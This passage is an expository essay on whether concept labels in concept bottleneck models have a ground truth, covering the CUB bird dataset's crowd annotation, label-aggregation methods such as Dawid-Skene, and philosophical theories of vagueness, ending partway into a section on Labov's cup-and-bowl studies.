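# Whether concept labels have a ground truth: annotation noise, vague concepts and how users read concept names

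## Concept labels in concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a machine-learning classifier that first predicts which named features, called concepts, are present in an input such as a photograph. It then predicts a class, such as the species of a bird, from those concept predictions alone. The concepts for a bird might include "grey wing" and "black crown". A person can read the predicted concepts, change any they disagree with, and see whether the predicted class changes. To build a CBM, developers need a dataset that labels which concepts are present in each image, and they train and evaluate the model as if each label had one correct value. This assumption seems harmless for many concepts, but when a wing's colour is between grey and brown, it is much less clear what the correct value would be, or whether there is one.

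### One bird, from photograph to species

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues named the design in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), though similar classifiers go back to at least 2009. They write the model as f(g(x)), where g takes an image x and returns one number per concept, which can be read as the probability that the concept is present. The function f takes only those numbers and returns the class. In their bird model, g is a large image network and f is a single linear layer, so each concept adds a fixed weight, positive or negative, to the score of each species.

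Suppose the photograph shows a Gray Catbird, a slate-grey bird with a black cap. Here are three of its concepts, with invented numbers:

| Concept | Output of g | Weight for Gray Catbird | Weight for Mockingbird | Value after the user's correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| grey wing | 0.9 | 2 | 2 | 0.9 |
| black crown | 0.2 | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| grey crown | 0.8 | −1 | 2 | 0 |

Multiplying each output by its weight and adding the results gives the catbird a score of 1.6 and the mockingbird 3.0, so the model predicts "Mockingbird". A user looks at the photograph, sees a black cap, and sets "black crown" to 1 and "grey crown" to 0. Applying f to the new values gives the catbird 4.8 and the mockingbird −0.2, so the prediction changes to "Gray Catbird". Replacing a predicted concept value and predicting the class again is called an intervention.

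In Koh and colleagues' own bird experiments, a program simulated the expert by replacing the model's concept predictions with the values recorded in the dataset, one whole group at a time (for instance, every crown colour). Where f reads raw scores instead of probabilities, they set the score to the 5th or 95th percentile of its range in training. Without interventions, their bird models misclassified 20 to 24% of test photographs, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network of the same kind. Interventions cut the error substantially, but only after several groups were corrected. Koh and colleagues call these results optimistic because the simulated expert never makes a mistake and every bird of a species has the same concept values.

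### What "the concept" refers to

The phrase "the concept black crown" can refer to four different things. The name is the two words on the screen. The label is a 0 or a 1 in a file. The property is the actual colouring of the feathers on a particular bird's head. The user's idea is what the user takes "black crown" to require, including whether very dark brown counts or whether a black stripe over a grey head is enough.

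Developers train g, the concept predictor, as if each label matched the bird's actual property. They adjust g until its outputs match the labels, and the loss they minimise doesn't include the feathers' actual colour. If workers tended to label dark brown feathers "black", g would learn to do the same and would count as correct.

Evaluation relies on the same assumption. Developers compare the outputs of g with labels on held-out photographs, but those labels come from the same procedure as the training labels, so the comparison can't reveal a bias that both sets share. Koh and colleagues take high accuracy on these labels as evidence that a model's predictions line up with "the true concepts", but that inference is only as good as the labels. They also caution that on a skewed set of test images, a model can score well by using cues that merely accompany the concept.

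Intervention places the strictest requirements on a concept name. The name has to call up an idea in the user, the idea has to pick out a property of the bird, and that property has to be the one behind the numbers from which f learned. Those numbers depend on the training scheme. Koh and colleagues' "independent" version trains f on the labels, the "sequential" version trains f on the outputs of an already trained g, and the "joint" version trains both functions together. In the last two, f learns what a score from g implies about the species, which may not be what the name suggests. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, describe how this can go wrong. If the score for "curved beak" tracks cues to the species elsewhere in the picture, f learns to treat it as general evidence about species. A person who inspects the beak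 and corrects the score then supplies a number whose meaning is different from that of the scores f learned from. Saralajew and colleagues tested whether scores depend on the right part of the bird, but did not test interventions.

The user may also have no definite value to give. Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, point out that such systems typically treat the person as an "oracle" who is always confident and right. But even an expert can be unsure about the tail if a branch is in front of it.

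### How crowd workers labelled CUB

Most of the evidence on these assumptions comes from one dataset, usually known as CUB. Wah, Branson and colleagues (2011) present it in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*. It contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, which they gathered from the photo site Flickr. They took their vocabulary from an online tool for identifying birds. It has 28 groups of attributes, such as belly colour or bill shape, which break down into 312 attributes that are each either present or absent. Belly colour, for example, has 15 options. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, answered 28 questions about each image, giving roughly 330,000 answers and 3.7 million present-or-absent labels.

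Wah and colleagues do not say how many workers labelled each attribute in CUB. Koh and colleagues state that a single crowd worker, not a birding expert, supplied each annotation, while Saralajew and colleagues describe one annotator per image. These accounts differ if separate workers answered separate questions about the same bird, but on either account each attribute label came from one worker. By contrast, five workers per image located each of 15 body parts, and Wah and colleagues used the median of their clicks as the "ground truth" (their quotation marks). Collins and colleagues note that the released annotations do not identify the worker, so CUB offers no direct way to compare two workers on the same bird, or to find careless workers and set their answers aside.

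Workers also recorded how sure they were, on a scale that Saralajew and colleagues describe as 1 (not observable), 2 ("guessing"), 3 ("probably") and 4 ("definitely"). According to a copy of the dataset's README file that the GitHub user shiyegao hosts in *cub200*, each record holds an image, an attribute, a 0 or 1 for presence, a certainty and the time the worker took. Presence has no third value, so a worker who could not see the legs still left a 0 or a 1 for every leg colour, and only the certainty field shows that the value means little.

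The scale is also coarse because, as Collins and colleagues report, workers gave one certainty mark for a whole group of attributes. Someone torn between two bill shapes, but quite sure that the bill was none of the others, could only mark the entire answer "probably". *Tell Me How Sure You Are* (2026), a study of how to pass such uncertainty on to large AI models, takes the marks to express the annotator's certainty. That is the natural reading, but the mark does not distinguish between an annotator who chose "probably" because the picture was blurred and one who might have chosen it because the wing looked halfway between grey and brown in a sharp picture.

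Wah and colleagues warned that attributes are open to more "annotation error and user subjectivity" than species labels are.

### From 312 attributes to 112 class-level labels

Koh and colleagues judged the individual labels too noisy to use directly. They write that some workers might label a species' belly red while others label it rufous, a reddish brown. They therefore replaced image-level labels, which workers gave to individual images, with class-level labels, which all images of a species share and which are set by majority vote. If more than 50% of the crow photographs carry the label "black wing", every crow photograph gets that label. They then dropped any attribute that was present, after the vote, in fewer than 10 of the 200 species, which left 112 attributes.

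CBMs do not require this step. In the same paper, the model that grades arthritis from knee x-rays uses concept values that radiologists provided for each image. But the 112 class-level labels became the standard material for work on CUB, and they describe species rather than the individual images that the workers annotated. The dataset has about 1.3 million pairs of an image and a concept, but their labels come from only 22,400 values, one for each species and concept.

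*Source code for torch_concepts.data.datasets.cub*, from the open-source library PyTorch Concepts, lists the 112 attributes that were kept. All 28 groups keep at least one attribute, and by a count of that list, 82 of the 112 are colours of some part of the bird. The list includes "grey wing" and "black crown" but no red or rufous attribute for any part. The filter for rare attributes probably explains much of this, but majority voting can also remove a colour when workers split between two names for it. If 45% of workers called a species' belly red and another 45% called it rufous, neither name would pass half, and the species would be given neither label.

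The vote also discards real differences within a species. Koh and colleagues say that their approximation is "mostly true", with exceptions where something blocks the view or where sex or age changes a bird's appearance. Male Red-winged Blackbirds, for example, are black, while females are streaky brown. If most of the photographs show males, every female is wrongly labelled "black wing". A user who looks at a female and enters "brown wing" describes the bird correctly but moves the model away from the right species.

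Hidden parts cause a similar problem at test time. Koh and colleagues write in their main text that they replace a predicted value only if the feature is visible in the photograph, but in their appendix they write that they set every concept that is not visible to 0. For a swimming duck, the first rule would leave the model's guess about leg colour unchanged, while the second would mark every leg colour as absent. Under the second rule, "absent" can mean either that the bird lacks the feature or that nobody can tell from the photograph.

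### Concept accuracy and agreement beyond chance

Concept accuracy is the share of predicted concept values that match the labels. For n images and k concepts, with each prediction rounded to 0 or 1:

concept accuracy = (number of pairs where prediction = label) / (n × k)

Koh and colleagues' bird models reach about 97% on this measure, but two things inflate the figure. First, Saralajew and colleagues point out that all images of a species share their labels, so a model that recognises the species can get every concept right, including those about the beak, without detecting the beak. Second, most concepts are absent from most images. Koh and colleagues report an average of about one present label to nine absent ones, and for a concept with that ratio, always answering "absent" is right 90% of the time.

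The same problem affects comparisons between two sets of human labels. Saralajew and colleagues found, for example, that class-level and image-level labels in CUB agree on about 82% of pairs, which is a raw percentage. The usual remedy is a chance-corrected measure, most often Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if the two sets of labels were independent but each kept its own rate of "present". If the share of images labeled "present" is a in set A and b in set B, then p_e = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level.

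Below are two invented attributes, each with 1,000 images and each with 82% raw agreement.

| | Rare attribute | Common attribute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both sets mark it present | 20 | 410 |
| Only set A marks it present | 80 | 90 |
| Only set B marks it present | 100 | 90 |
| Both sets mark it absent | 800 | 410 |
| Raw agreement (p_o) | 82% | 82% |
| Agreement expected by chance (p_e) | 80.4% | 50% |
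| Kappa | 0.08 | 0.64 |

The two sets mostly overlap on which birds have the common attribute, but they overlap little on the rare one. Of the 100 images labeled as having the rare attribute in set A, only 20 have the same label in set B. Almost all of the 82% agreement comes from birds that clearly lack the attribute.

When an attribute is very rare, a few disagreements sharply lower kappa, so a low kappa does not prove that workers were guessing. Kappa also does not show why they disagreed.

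### Error, ambiguity, vagueness and unseen parts

A label can be in doubt for at least four reasons, and a table of 0s and 1s does not separate them.

- Error is a label that the worker would take back on a second look, as when someone clicks "white wing" for a crow.
- Ambiguity is a name with two or more distinct meanings: "white wing" can mean a wing that is white overall or a wing with white on it, and a mockingbird, with white patches on grey wings, has only the latter.
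- Vagueness is a borderline case that full information about the bird would not obviously settle, such as the wing of a Western Wood-Pewee, which a worker may see perfectly well and still find no more grey than brown.
- An unseen part has a property that the photograph does not show, like the legs of a swimming mallard.

The remedies differ too. A second worker would probably catch the mistake about the white crow, a written definition would settle the mockingbird's label, and another photograph would settle the mallard's. None of these obviously helps with the pewee, unless the definition adds a boundary that the ordinary meaning of "grey" lacks.

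### Three views and four questions

People who take the crow as the typical case will tend to think that every concept has a correct value in every image, which labels measure well or badly. Koh and colleagues call the annotations "noisy" and use a vote to clean them, which fits this view. People who think of the pewee are more likely to say that many concepts have no sharp boundary, so the worker who hesitated may have missed nothing (philosophers dispute whether such concepts have a sharp boundary that we can't know). The mockingbird suggests a third view, that a concept means what its user takes the name to mean, so the same label can be right for one reader and wrong for another. One can hold different views about different concepts among the 112. The disagreement is over which view covers most of them, and it depends on four questions.

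1. Where do the disagreements in the CUB labels come from? If slips and hidden parts account for nearly all of them, there is little left for the other two views to explain.
2. Do expertise, clear images and written definitions remove disagreement? They should, if each concept has a correct value that people can find. If boundaries are blurred, some disagreement should survive among careful experts, and it should cluster on the in-between colours and shapes.
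3. Do people give the same concept name the same meaning? If they do, developers can safely ignore the user's idea. If they do not, a model can match its labels perfectly and still mislead the person who reads its output.
4. Should models learn corrected labels or graded ones? A label of 0.5 for the pewee's wing expresses ignorance if the wing has a correct value, and may be an accurate description if it has none.

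## The view that each concept has one correct label

According to one view of concept labels, a bird's wing either is grey or isn't, and a worker who gives the wrong answer has made a measurement error. On this view, disagreement between workers doesn't show that the label has no correct answer. Ten people guessing a bird's length from a photograph will probably give several different lengths, even though the bird has a definite length.

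If each concept has one correct label, developers can try to estimate it from several imperfect answers, or train a model to tolerate labeling errors.

### Voting on a hidden value

In the simplest version, each image has a hidden value, 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent. Every annotator has the same probability of reporting that value correctly, and their errors are independent, so for a given hidden value, one annotator's mistake doesn't change the probability that another will make one.

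Suppose that each annotator is right 80% of the time and that three of them vote. The majority is correct if all three are right, or if exactly two are, which can happen in three ways:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

With five annotators, the majority is correct if five, four or three are right:

0.8⁵ + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² = 0.3277 + 0.4096 + 0.2048 = 0.942

If annotators are independent and each is right 80% of the time, three give a correct majority 89.6% of the time, five 94.2%, and nine about 98%. The Marquis de Condorcet proved the general result in 1785, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets it out in modern form. If voters are independent and each is right more than half the time, a larger (odd-sized) group is more likely to be right, and the probability approaches 1 as the group grows. If each is right less than half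 the time, voting lowers accuracy. For example, three annotators who are each right 40% of the time give a correct majority only 35% of the time.

A majority vote isn't possible for a single CUB photograph, because only one worker labelled each attribute. Koh and colleagues instead take the vote across photographs of different birds of the same species.

### The Dawid and Skene model

A majority vote gives a careless annotator the same weight as a careful one. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) presents a model that estimates each annotator's error rates even when nobody knows the true answers. The paper applies the model to patient records, which contain measurement errors.

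For a concept that is either present or absent, the model's unknowns are the true value for each image, the concept's prevalence (the share of images in which it is truly present), and each annotator's sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the probability of answering "present" when the concept is present, and specificity is the probability of answering "absent" when it is absent. If there are more than two possible answers, a table called a confusion matrix replaces these two numbers for each annotator. It gives, for example, the probabilities that the annotator calls a truly grey wing grey, brown or buff.

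The estimation works as follows:

1. For each image, make a first guess at the probability that the concept is present. The share of annotators who marked it present will do.
2. Use these probabilities to estimate the prevalence and each annotator's error rates. To get a worker's sensitivity, add up the probabilities of the images that she marked present, then divide by the sum over all the images that she labelled.
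3. Use the new error rates to recalculate the probability for each image.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

This is an instance of the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, and *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives the formulas for both repeated steps. Step 3 applies Bayes' rule. Suppose a concept is present in half of the images. Whether it is present or absent, Ann is right 90% of the time, and Ben and Cal are each right 60% of the time. Ann marks an image "present" and the other two mark it "absent". If the concept is present, the probability of these answers is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If it is absent, the probability is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. The probability that the concept is present is therefore 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.036), or 80%, so the model's label is "present" even though two of the three annotators chose "absent".

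It may seem odd that anyone could learn Ann's accuracy without an answer key, but the information is in how often the annotators agree. If two annotators are right with probabilities a and b, and their errors are independent, they agree with probability ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). Rearranging gives:

2 × (agreement rate) − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1)

Ann agrees with Ben on 58% of images and with Cal on 58%, while Ben and Cal agree on 52%. The left-hand side is 0.16 for each pair that includes Ann and 0.04 for the pair that doesn't. Multiplying the two values for Ann's pairs and dividing by the third gives 0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04 = 0.64, which equals (2a − 1)² for Ann, so she is right 90% of the time.

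The equation also has a second solution, in which she is right 10% of the time, because the agreement rates would be the same if all three annotators had their accuracies reversed. The answers alone can't rule this out, so researchers usually assume that annotators are mostly right. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026), which combines the answers of two AI classifiers, builds this assumption into its starting probabilities and also uses 400 human-labelled examples to anchor the estimates.

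Dawid and Skene's abstract calls the EM algorithm "slow but sure", but *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) points out that the quality of its solution is hard to characterise in general, because the function it tries to maximise can have several peaks. According to *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2021), nobody understood in 1979 when annotators' answers were enough to determine their error rates, though later work has settled some special cases.

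### When annotators make the same mistakes

The independence assumption, as stated in *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021), is that an annotator's response depends on the item only through its true label. This is stronger than it looks, because it implies that a grey wing in a photograph is as easy to label in deep shade as in bright light, which is plainly false.

Annotators who never speak to each other can still make the same mistakes, because they look at the same picture. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists shared evidence, shared concepts and shared conditions such as noise or heat as causes of correlated votes. Suppose, for instance, that 80% of photographs are clear, and each annotator is right about 95% of those. In the other 20%, evening light makes brown wings look grey, and each annotator is right only 20% of the time. Each annotator's overall accuracy is still 80%, but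 voting no longer does much:

| Annotators voting | Majority correct, independent errors | Majority correct, some photographs misleading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 81.5% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 81.1% |

With more annotators, the last column falls back towards 80%, because a large crowd gets nearly all the clear photographs right and nearly all the misleading ones wrong.

The Dawid and Skene model can do worse than a simple vote when annotators share mistakes, because it assumes their errors are independent and treats their agreement as evidence that they are reliable. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) gives an example with three AI annotators, two of which share much of their training data and tend to make the same mistakes. In this example, a method that assumes independence returns the wrong label even when it starts from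 the correct error rates for each annotator.

This also happens in practice. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested ways to combine the verdicts of several language models. On one of four datasets, the Dawid and Skene method was right 70.7% of the time, less often than a majority vote. Choosing models from different developers barely reduced the correlation between their errors (0.39 on average, against about 0.44 for models from the same developer). Crowd workers may well be less alike than language models are, but they all see the same photograph, so their errors can still be correlated.

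Medical testing is a closer parallel to concept labelling. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* notes that every test for a disease may be less sensitive in mild cases, so the tests tend to miss the same patients. Similarly, annotators labelling "grey wing" will tend to miss the same faintly grey wings.

None of this is a reason to go back to a single annotator. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* found in simulations that wrongly assuming independence biases estimates of test accuracy, but is still much better than treating one imperfect test as the truth. Developers who take CUB's image-level labels at face value are doing the latter.

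### When annotators answer different questions

Suppose five workers label 100 birds for the concept "white wing" without making mistakes. Three take the name to mean a wing that is white overall, and two take it to mean a wing with any white on it. Of the birds, 20 have wholly white wings, 30 have partly white wings, like the mockingbird, and 50 have no white on their wings. The first three workers mark the concept present for 20 birds, and the other two mark it present for 50.

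Starting from the shares of votes, the Dawid and Skene procedure converges on the majority's reading and labels all 30 partly white wings "absent". It estimates the two minority workers' specificity at 62.5%, because they answered "absent" for only 50 of the 80 birds that lack the concept under that reading. Workers who made no mistakes are therefore assigned an error rate of 37.5% on those birds. If one of the three majority workers had read the name the other way, the procedure would have converged on the other reading and changed the "correct" label of 30 birds.

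The Stanford Encyclopedia makes a similar point about elections. If it is unclear whether voters are choosing the candidate who best serves the public good or the one who best satisfies citizens' preferences, it is also unclear which result would be correct. The theorems still apply in principle, but only once someone has settled that question.

### When there may be no correct value

Dietrich and Spiekermann, in a chapter also called *Jury Theorems*, say that the main metaphysical assumption behind these theorems is that an objectively correct alternative exists. If that assumption fails, nothing in the output shows it. For example, the Western Wood-Pewee's wing is somewhere between grey and brown. Suppose that five workers, each of whom is right about 80% of birds whose wing colour is clear, split three to two in favour of "grey". If half the birds in the dataset have grey wings, opposing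 votes cancel out, and the one vote left over gives a probability of 80% that the wing is grey. If 100 such workers split 51 to 49, two votes are left over and the probability rises to 94%. An almost even split may be the best evidence that the wing is a borderline case, but the model converts it into a high probability that the wing is grey.

Newer models allow for difficult images. Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, argue that the "gold standards" used in training are often biased and almost always noisy, and that the Dawid and Skene model misses patterns in the way people rate. They add terms for how difficult each item is, how well it separates good raters from bad ones, and how easily raters can guess it. A simpler model, GLAD, gives the probability that an annotator labels an image correctly as:

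1 / (1 + exp(−αβ))

α is the annotator's ability and β is how easy the image is. At β = 0, every annotator is right half the time, whatever their ability. This works much better for the pewee, because the model can now produce a probability near one half instead of near-certainty.

Under the model, the pewee's wing still has a correct value, and half the workers got it wrong. Because the model can fit even an evenly split vote this way, a good fit is not evidence that the value exists. Han and colleagues themselves call what they infer "consensus categories", which seems to me a more accurate name for what any of these models recovers.

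### Experts and the world as judges

The grounds for believing in a correct value must come from elsewhere, possibly from two arguments in the philosophy of language. Hilary Putnam admitted in 1975 that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech. His word "elm" still applied to elms and not to beeches, because some people in his community could tell them apart. He called this the division of linguistic labour, in which most speakers learn a word without being able to identify what it applies to and rely on the few who can.

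Putnam also argued that the world helps to fix what a word applies to. He imagined a planet where the rivers hold a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical make-up. That liquid isn't water, even if nobody on either planet knows enough chemistry to tell. Tyler Burge writes in *Other Bodies* that the argument works for any fairly non-theoretical word for a natural kind, such as "aluminum", "elm" or "mackerel".

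Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, makes the social part of the argument with the example of a patient who has many true beliefs about his arthritis but also believes that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him that it can't have, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, and he accepts the correction. Burge then imagines the same man, with the same body, experiences and history, in a community where doctors also use "arthritis" for ailments outside the joints. There, the man's word doesn't mean arthritis, so he doesn't have the false belief that he has in the first case. The man is internally the same in both cases, so what he believes must depend partly on how other people use the word.

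If this is right, a whole crowd of laypeople can be wrong about a concept. This supports the idea of a correct label, but it also makes voting a less reliable way to find that label, because annotators who share a misunderstanding will agree on the wrong answer.

How far the argument reaches depends on the concept:

- **Crown.** A worker might think that a bird's crown is a raised tuft of feathers. To ornithologists, it is the top of the head, and the worker would presumably accept the correction, as Burge's patient did. But the concept in CUB is "black crown", and an ornithologist has no obvious authority over how dark a brown must be to count as black.
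- **Oedema.** This is swelling caused by excess fluid in the tissue. A radiologist who sees no fluid on an x-ray can be wrong about the patient, and another test may prove it. The argument is at its strongest here, although doctors still have to decide how much fluid is excessive.
- **Medium size.** No hidden mechanism unites medium-sized birds, and no experts know what "medium" really means. A bird that is medium-sized among songbirds is small among geese.

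Most CUB concepts are colours. For these, the argument establishes which part of the bird to look at, but not whether the colour word applies. Some philosophers, known as epistemicists, think that even "grey" has a sharp boundary that we can't know, but their view needs a separate argument.

### Correct by written protocol

The other, simpler ground is that the people who build a dataset can define a concept explicitly where ordinary language doesn't. Putnam (1970), in *Is Semantics Possible?*, observed that a few general names, such as "bachelor", have an explicit definition, but most do not. Once a written protocol defines the concept, the correct label is whatever the protocol implies.

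This works well for "medium size", where the other argument fails. CUB's attribute list gives the range as 9 to 16 inches, so a bird of 10 inches is medium-sized and a bird of 8 inches is not. Workers will still make mistakes because photographs rarely include a scale, but the bird's actual length determines which label is correct, so the hidden-value model fits this case almost perfectly.

A protocol could do the same for "black crown" by including a diagram of the crown and a colour chart, and requiring that more than half of the area match one of the black samples. But somebody has to choose those samples, and a different choice would give different labels that were equally correct. The protocol provides a correct label for this dataset, and another dataset with the same concept name could have a different one.

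A protocol can even make the correct label for oedema differ from the fact that doctors care about. Suppose radiologists must mark oedema as present when certain signs are visible on the x-ray and as absent otherwise. The correct label under this protocol for a patient who has excess fluid but none of those signs is "absent", even though the patient has oedema.

A protocol also doesn't ensure that users mean the same thing by the name. A Blue Jay is about 11 inches long, so it counts as medium-sized under CUB's definition. A user who is used to geese and herons sees the words "medium size", decides that a jay is small, and changes the value to 0. The label is correct and the user's reading is reasonable, but if the model has learned to associate "medium size" with Blue Jays, the correction moves its prediction away from the right species. Displaying "9 to 16 inches" beside the name would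 probably fix this, but it would be harder to do the same for dozens of colours.

Burge's patient accepted his doctor's correction because he had meant by "arthritis" whatever doctors mean by it. A user who has never seen the annotation protocol does not intend to use "medium" as the protocol defines it, and has no reason to think the word means anything other than what they usually mean by it.

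## The view that many concepts have no sharp boundary

According to a second view of concept labels, the ordinary word "grey" has no sharp boundary, so when a written protocol uses a colour chart to give "grey wing" one, somebody has to choose where to put it. If so, neither "present" nor "absent" is obviously the correct label for a wing between grey and brown, like the Western Wood-Pewee's, and the hidden value that the Dawid and Skene model is meant to estimate may not exist for that wing.

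### From grey to blue in 200 steps

The usual argument for this view starts from the sorites paradox (named after the Greek word for "heap"), which historians generally credit to the Greek philosopher Eubulides. One grain of wheat doesn't make a heap, and adding one grain never turns a non-heap into a heap, so a million grains don't make a heap either.

It works just as well with colours. A row of 200 paint chips could run from plain grey at chip 1 to bright blue at chip 200, with each chip so slightly bluer than the one before that nobody can see the difference between neighbours.

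1. Chip 1 is grey.
2. If a chip is grey, the next chip is grey too.
3. Therefore, chip 200 is grey.

Both premises look true and the reasoning looks valid, but the conclusion is false. The argument also works in reverse. Chip 200 isn't grey, so chip 199 isn't, and eventually chip 1 isn't grey either. The obvious response is to reject the second premise, but that means that somewhere in the row a grey chip sits next to one that isn't grey, although the two look exactly alike.

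The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) gives three conditions for a sorites argument. The items must be ordered in a way that affects whether the word applies, neighbours must differ only slightly, and the word must be true of the first item and false of the last. One can easily build such a series between brown and buff, or between black and grey, so most of the colour concepts in CUB are open to the same argument.

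A worker who labelled each chip in the row "grey" or "not grey" would have to switch labels somewhere, and wherever she switched, she would give different labels to two neighbouring chips that look the same to her.

To compare the main replies to the paradox, suppose everyone agrees that chips 1 to 80 are grey and that chips 120 to 200 are not. A sharp, well-lit photograph shows a bird whose wing exactly matches chip 96. Should the label for "grey wing" be 1 or 0?

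### A boundary that nobody can find

Epistemicists think that there is a last grey chip and that we can't know which one it is. So they hold that the second premise is false and that vagueness is a kind of ignorance. Timothy Williamson's 1994 book on vagueness is probably the best-known defence of this view.

Williamson holds that the boundary depends on all of speakers' dispositions to use the word. Nobody could survey all of these dispositions, and nobody knows how they combine to fix a boundary. He also argues that looking harder wouldn't reveal it. Suppose chip 93 is the last grey chip. Someone who calls it grey is right only by luck, because they would have said the same about chip 94, which looks identical and isn't grey. People can therefore know that a chip is grey only if it lies some distance from the boundary.

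An epistemicist holds that the wing that matches chip 96 has a correct label, either 1 or 0. If nothing favours one place for the boundary over another, the last grey chip is equally likely to be any of the 40 chips from 80 to 119. The wing is grey if the last grey chip is number 96 or later, which covers 24 of the 40 possibilities, so the probability that the correct label is 1 is 0.6.

Epistemicism therefore supports the view that each concept has one correct label, even for colours, which the arguments from experts and hidden mechanisms don't cover. But it gives little help to someone who has to produce labels. Neither an ornithologist nor a better photograph would reveal the correct label for this wing. A vote among ten thousand people would give good evidence of how people use "grey", and their use helps to fix the boundary, but nobody knows whether the boundary falls where the majority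 stops calling things "grey".

The main objection to epistemicism is that it is counterintuitive, which even its defenders grant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* points out that the rule that sets a word's boundary from how people use it must itself be unknowable, since we could recognise the right rule only by checking that it gave the right boundaries. The entry also reports a related worry from Hartry Field, who denies that a rational person can fear having just passed the threshold into being old. One explanation is that anyone who understands the word "old" already knows it has no such threshold. An epistemicist can reply that someone who bets, for each chip in the row, that it is not the last grey one must lose one of those bets, because the row does go from grey to not grey.

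### True however you draw the line

Supervaluationists, following a 1975 paper by Kit Fine, think the meaning of "grey" leaves open where the line falls, so there are many acceptable ways to make the word precise. A line after chip 90 is acceptable, and so is a line after chip 110, but a line after chip 10 isn't, because it would exclude chips that are clearly grey. Supervaluationists count a sentence as true if it is true on every acceptable line, false if it is false on every one, and neither otherwise.

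If the acceptable lines are those after chips 80 to 119, then 24 of them make the wing grey and 16 don't, so the sentence "the wing is grey" is neither true nor false. The proportion doesn't matter in the theory, so the result would be the same if 39 of the 40 lines made the wing grey. Labels of 1 and 0 would both be wrong for this wing. The correct entry would be a blank or a third value, which CUB doesn't allow.

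Some statements about borderline wings are still true on this account. Suppose a second wing matches chip 90. Neither wing is definitely grey, but "if the bluer wing is grey, so is the other one" is true wherever one draws the line. This suggests that a dataset could contain correct comparisons between two wings even if it could not contain a correct label for either.

"Some chip is the last grey one" is also true for every acceptable place to draw the line, so the theory counts it as true. This sounds like the sharp boundary that the theory was meant to avoid. Supervaluationists reply that no particular chip can truly be called the last grey one. But then a statement that something exists can be true without being true of any particular thing, which many people find no easier to accept than a hidden boundary.

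Supervaluationism also has a problem that philosophers call higher-order vagueness. In the example, a line after chip 80 is acceptable and a line after chip 79 isn't. But if people can't say where grey ends, they presumably can't say exactly where *clearly* grey ends either. The theory therefore replaces one doubtful boundary with two, one at each end of the borderline cases. *On the Borders of Vagueness and the Vagueness of Borders*, by Rory Collins, argues that Rosanna Keefe's version of the theory fails for this reason.

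Adding a "borderline" button to an annotation form would raise the same problem. The button would help by letting workers avoid a forced choice about chip 96. But workers who disagree about where grey ends are likely to disagree about where borderline cases begin and end, so some of the disagreement would move to around chips 80 and 120.

### Partly true

If truth comes in degrees, "the chip is grey" can be fully true of chip 80, completely false of chip 120, and partly true in between. Suppose its truth falls by the same amount at each of the 40 steps, which is 0.025 per chip. The wing that matches chip 96 is 16 steps along, so the degree of truth, and the fitting label, is 1 − 16 × 0.025 = 0.6.

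Degree theories also explain rather well why the paradox is tempting. Under a common rule, named after the logician Jan Łukasiewicz, "if A, then B" falls short of fully true only by the amount that A is truer than B. Each step along the row is then at least 0.975 true, which is close enough to fully true that people readily accept it, but the small losses over 40 steps add up to the full difference between true and false.

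The source of the numbers is less clear. The even steps were an assumption, and a curve would fit the clear cases equally well and give the wing some other value, such as 0.7. Colour also has several dimensions. One wing may be bluer than another but also paler, with no fact about which is greyer. Single numbers can't represent this, because any two numbers are either equal or ranked. Higher-order vagueness also returns, since there is now a sharp line between the last fully grey chip and the first chip at 0.975, and another at every value below that. Mark Sainsbury objects that "you do not improve a bad idea by iterating it" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

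The same entry suggests the reply that a polygon with many short sides is a better model of a circle than a triangle is, even though no circle has sides. Similarly, 0.6 might describe the wing better than 0 or 1 without being exactly right. This seems to be the most sensible defence of graded concept labels, because developers need useful numbers more than a theory of truth. Rory Collins also thinks that fuzzy logic, a family of logics that includes the Łukasiewicz rule, may resolve the paradox.

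Philosophers have not settled on any of these theories, but what the theories agree on matters more for labelling. All three imply that chips 1 to 80 have a correct label and that a worker who marks chip 5 "not grey" has made a mistake. They also imply that nobody can know that 1 is the correct label for chip 96, whether because the fact cannot be discovered or because there is no such fact.

### Cups, bowls and bookends

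When philosophers reason through the paradox, "grey" seems to have no sharp boundary. Psychologists and linguists have tested how people use ordinary words.

In the early 1970s, the linguist William Labov studied when people call a container a cup and when they call it a bowl. The Université Sorbonne Nouvelle course handout *Sémantique distributionnelle* reproduces two of his findings. People are more likely to call a container a bowl if its relative diameter is larger, and also if it has food in it. So a definition based on shape, even one with an exact ratio, would not match how people use the two words.

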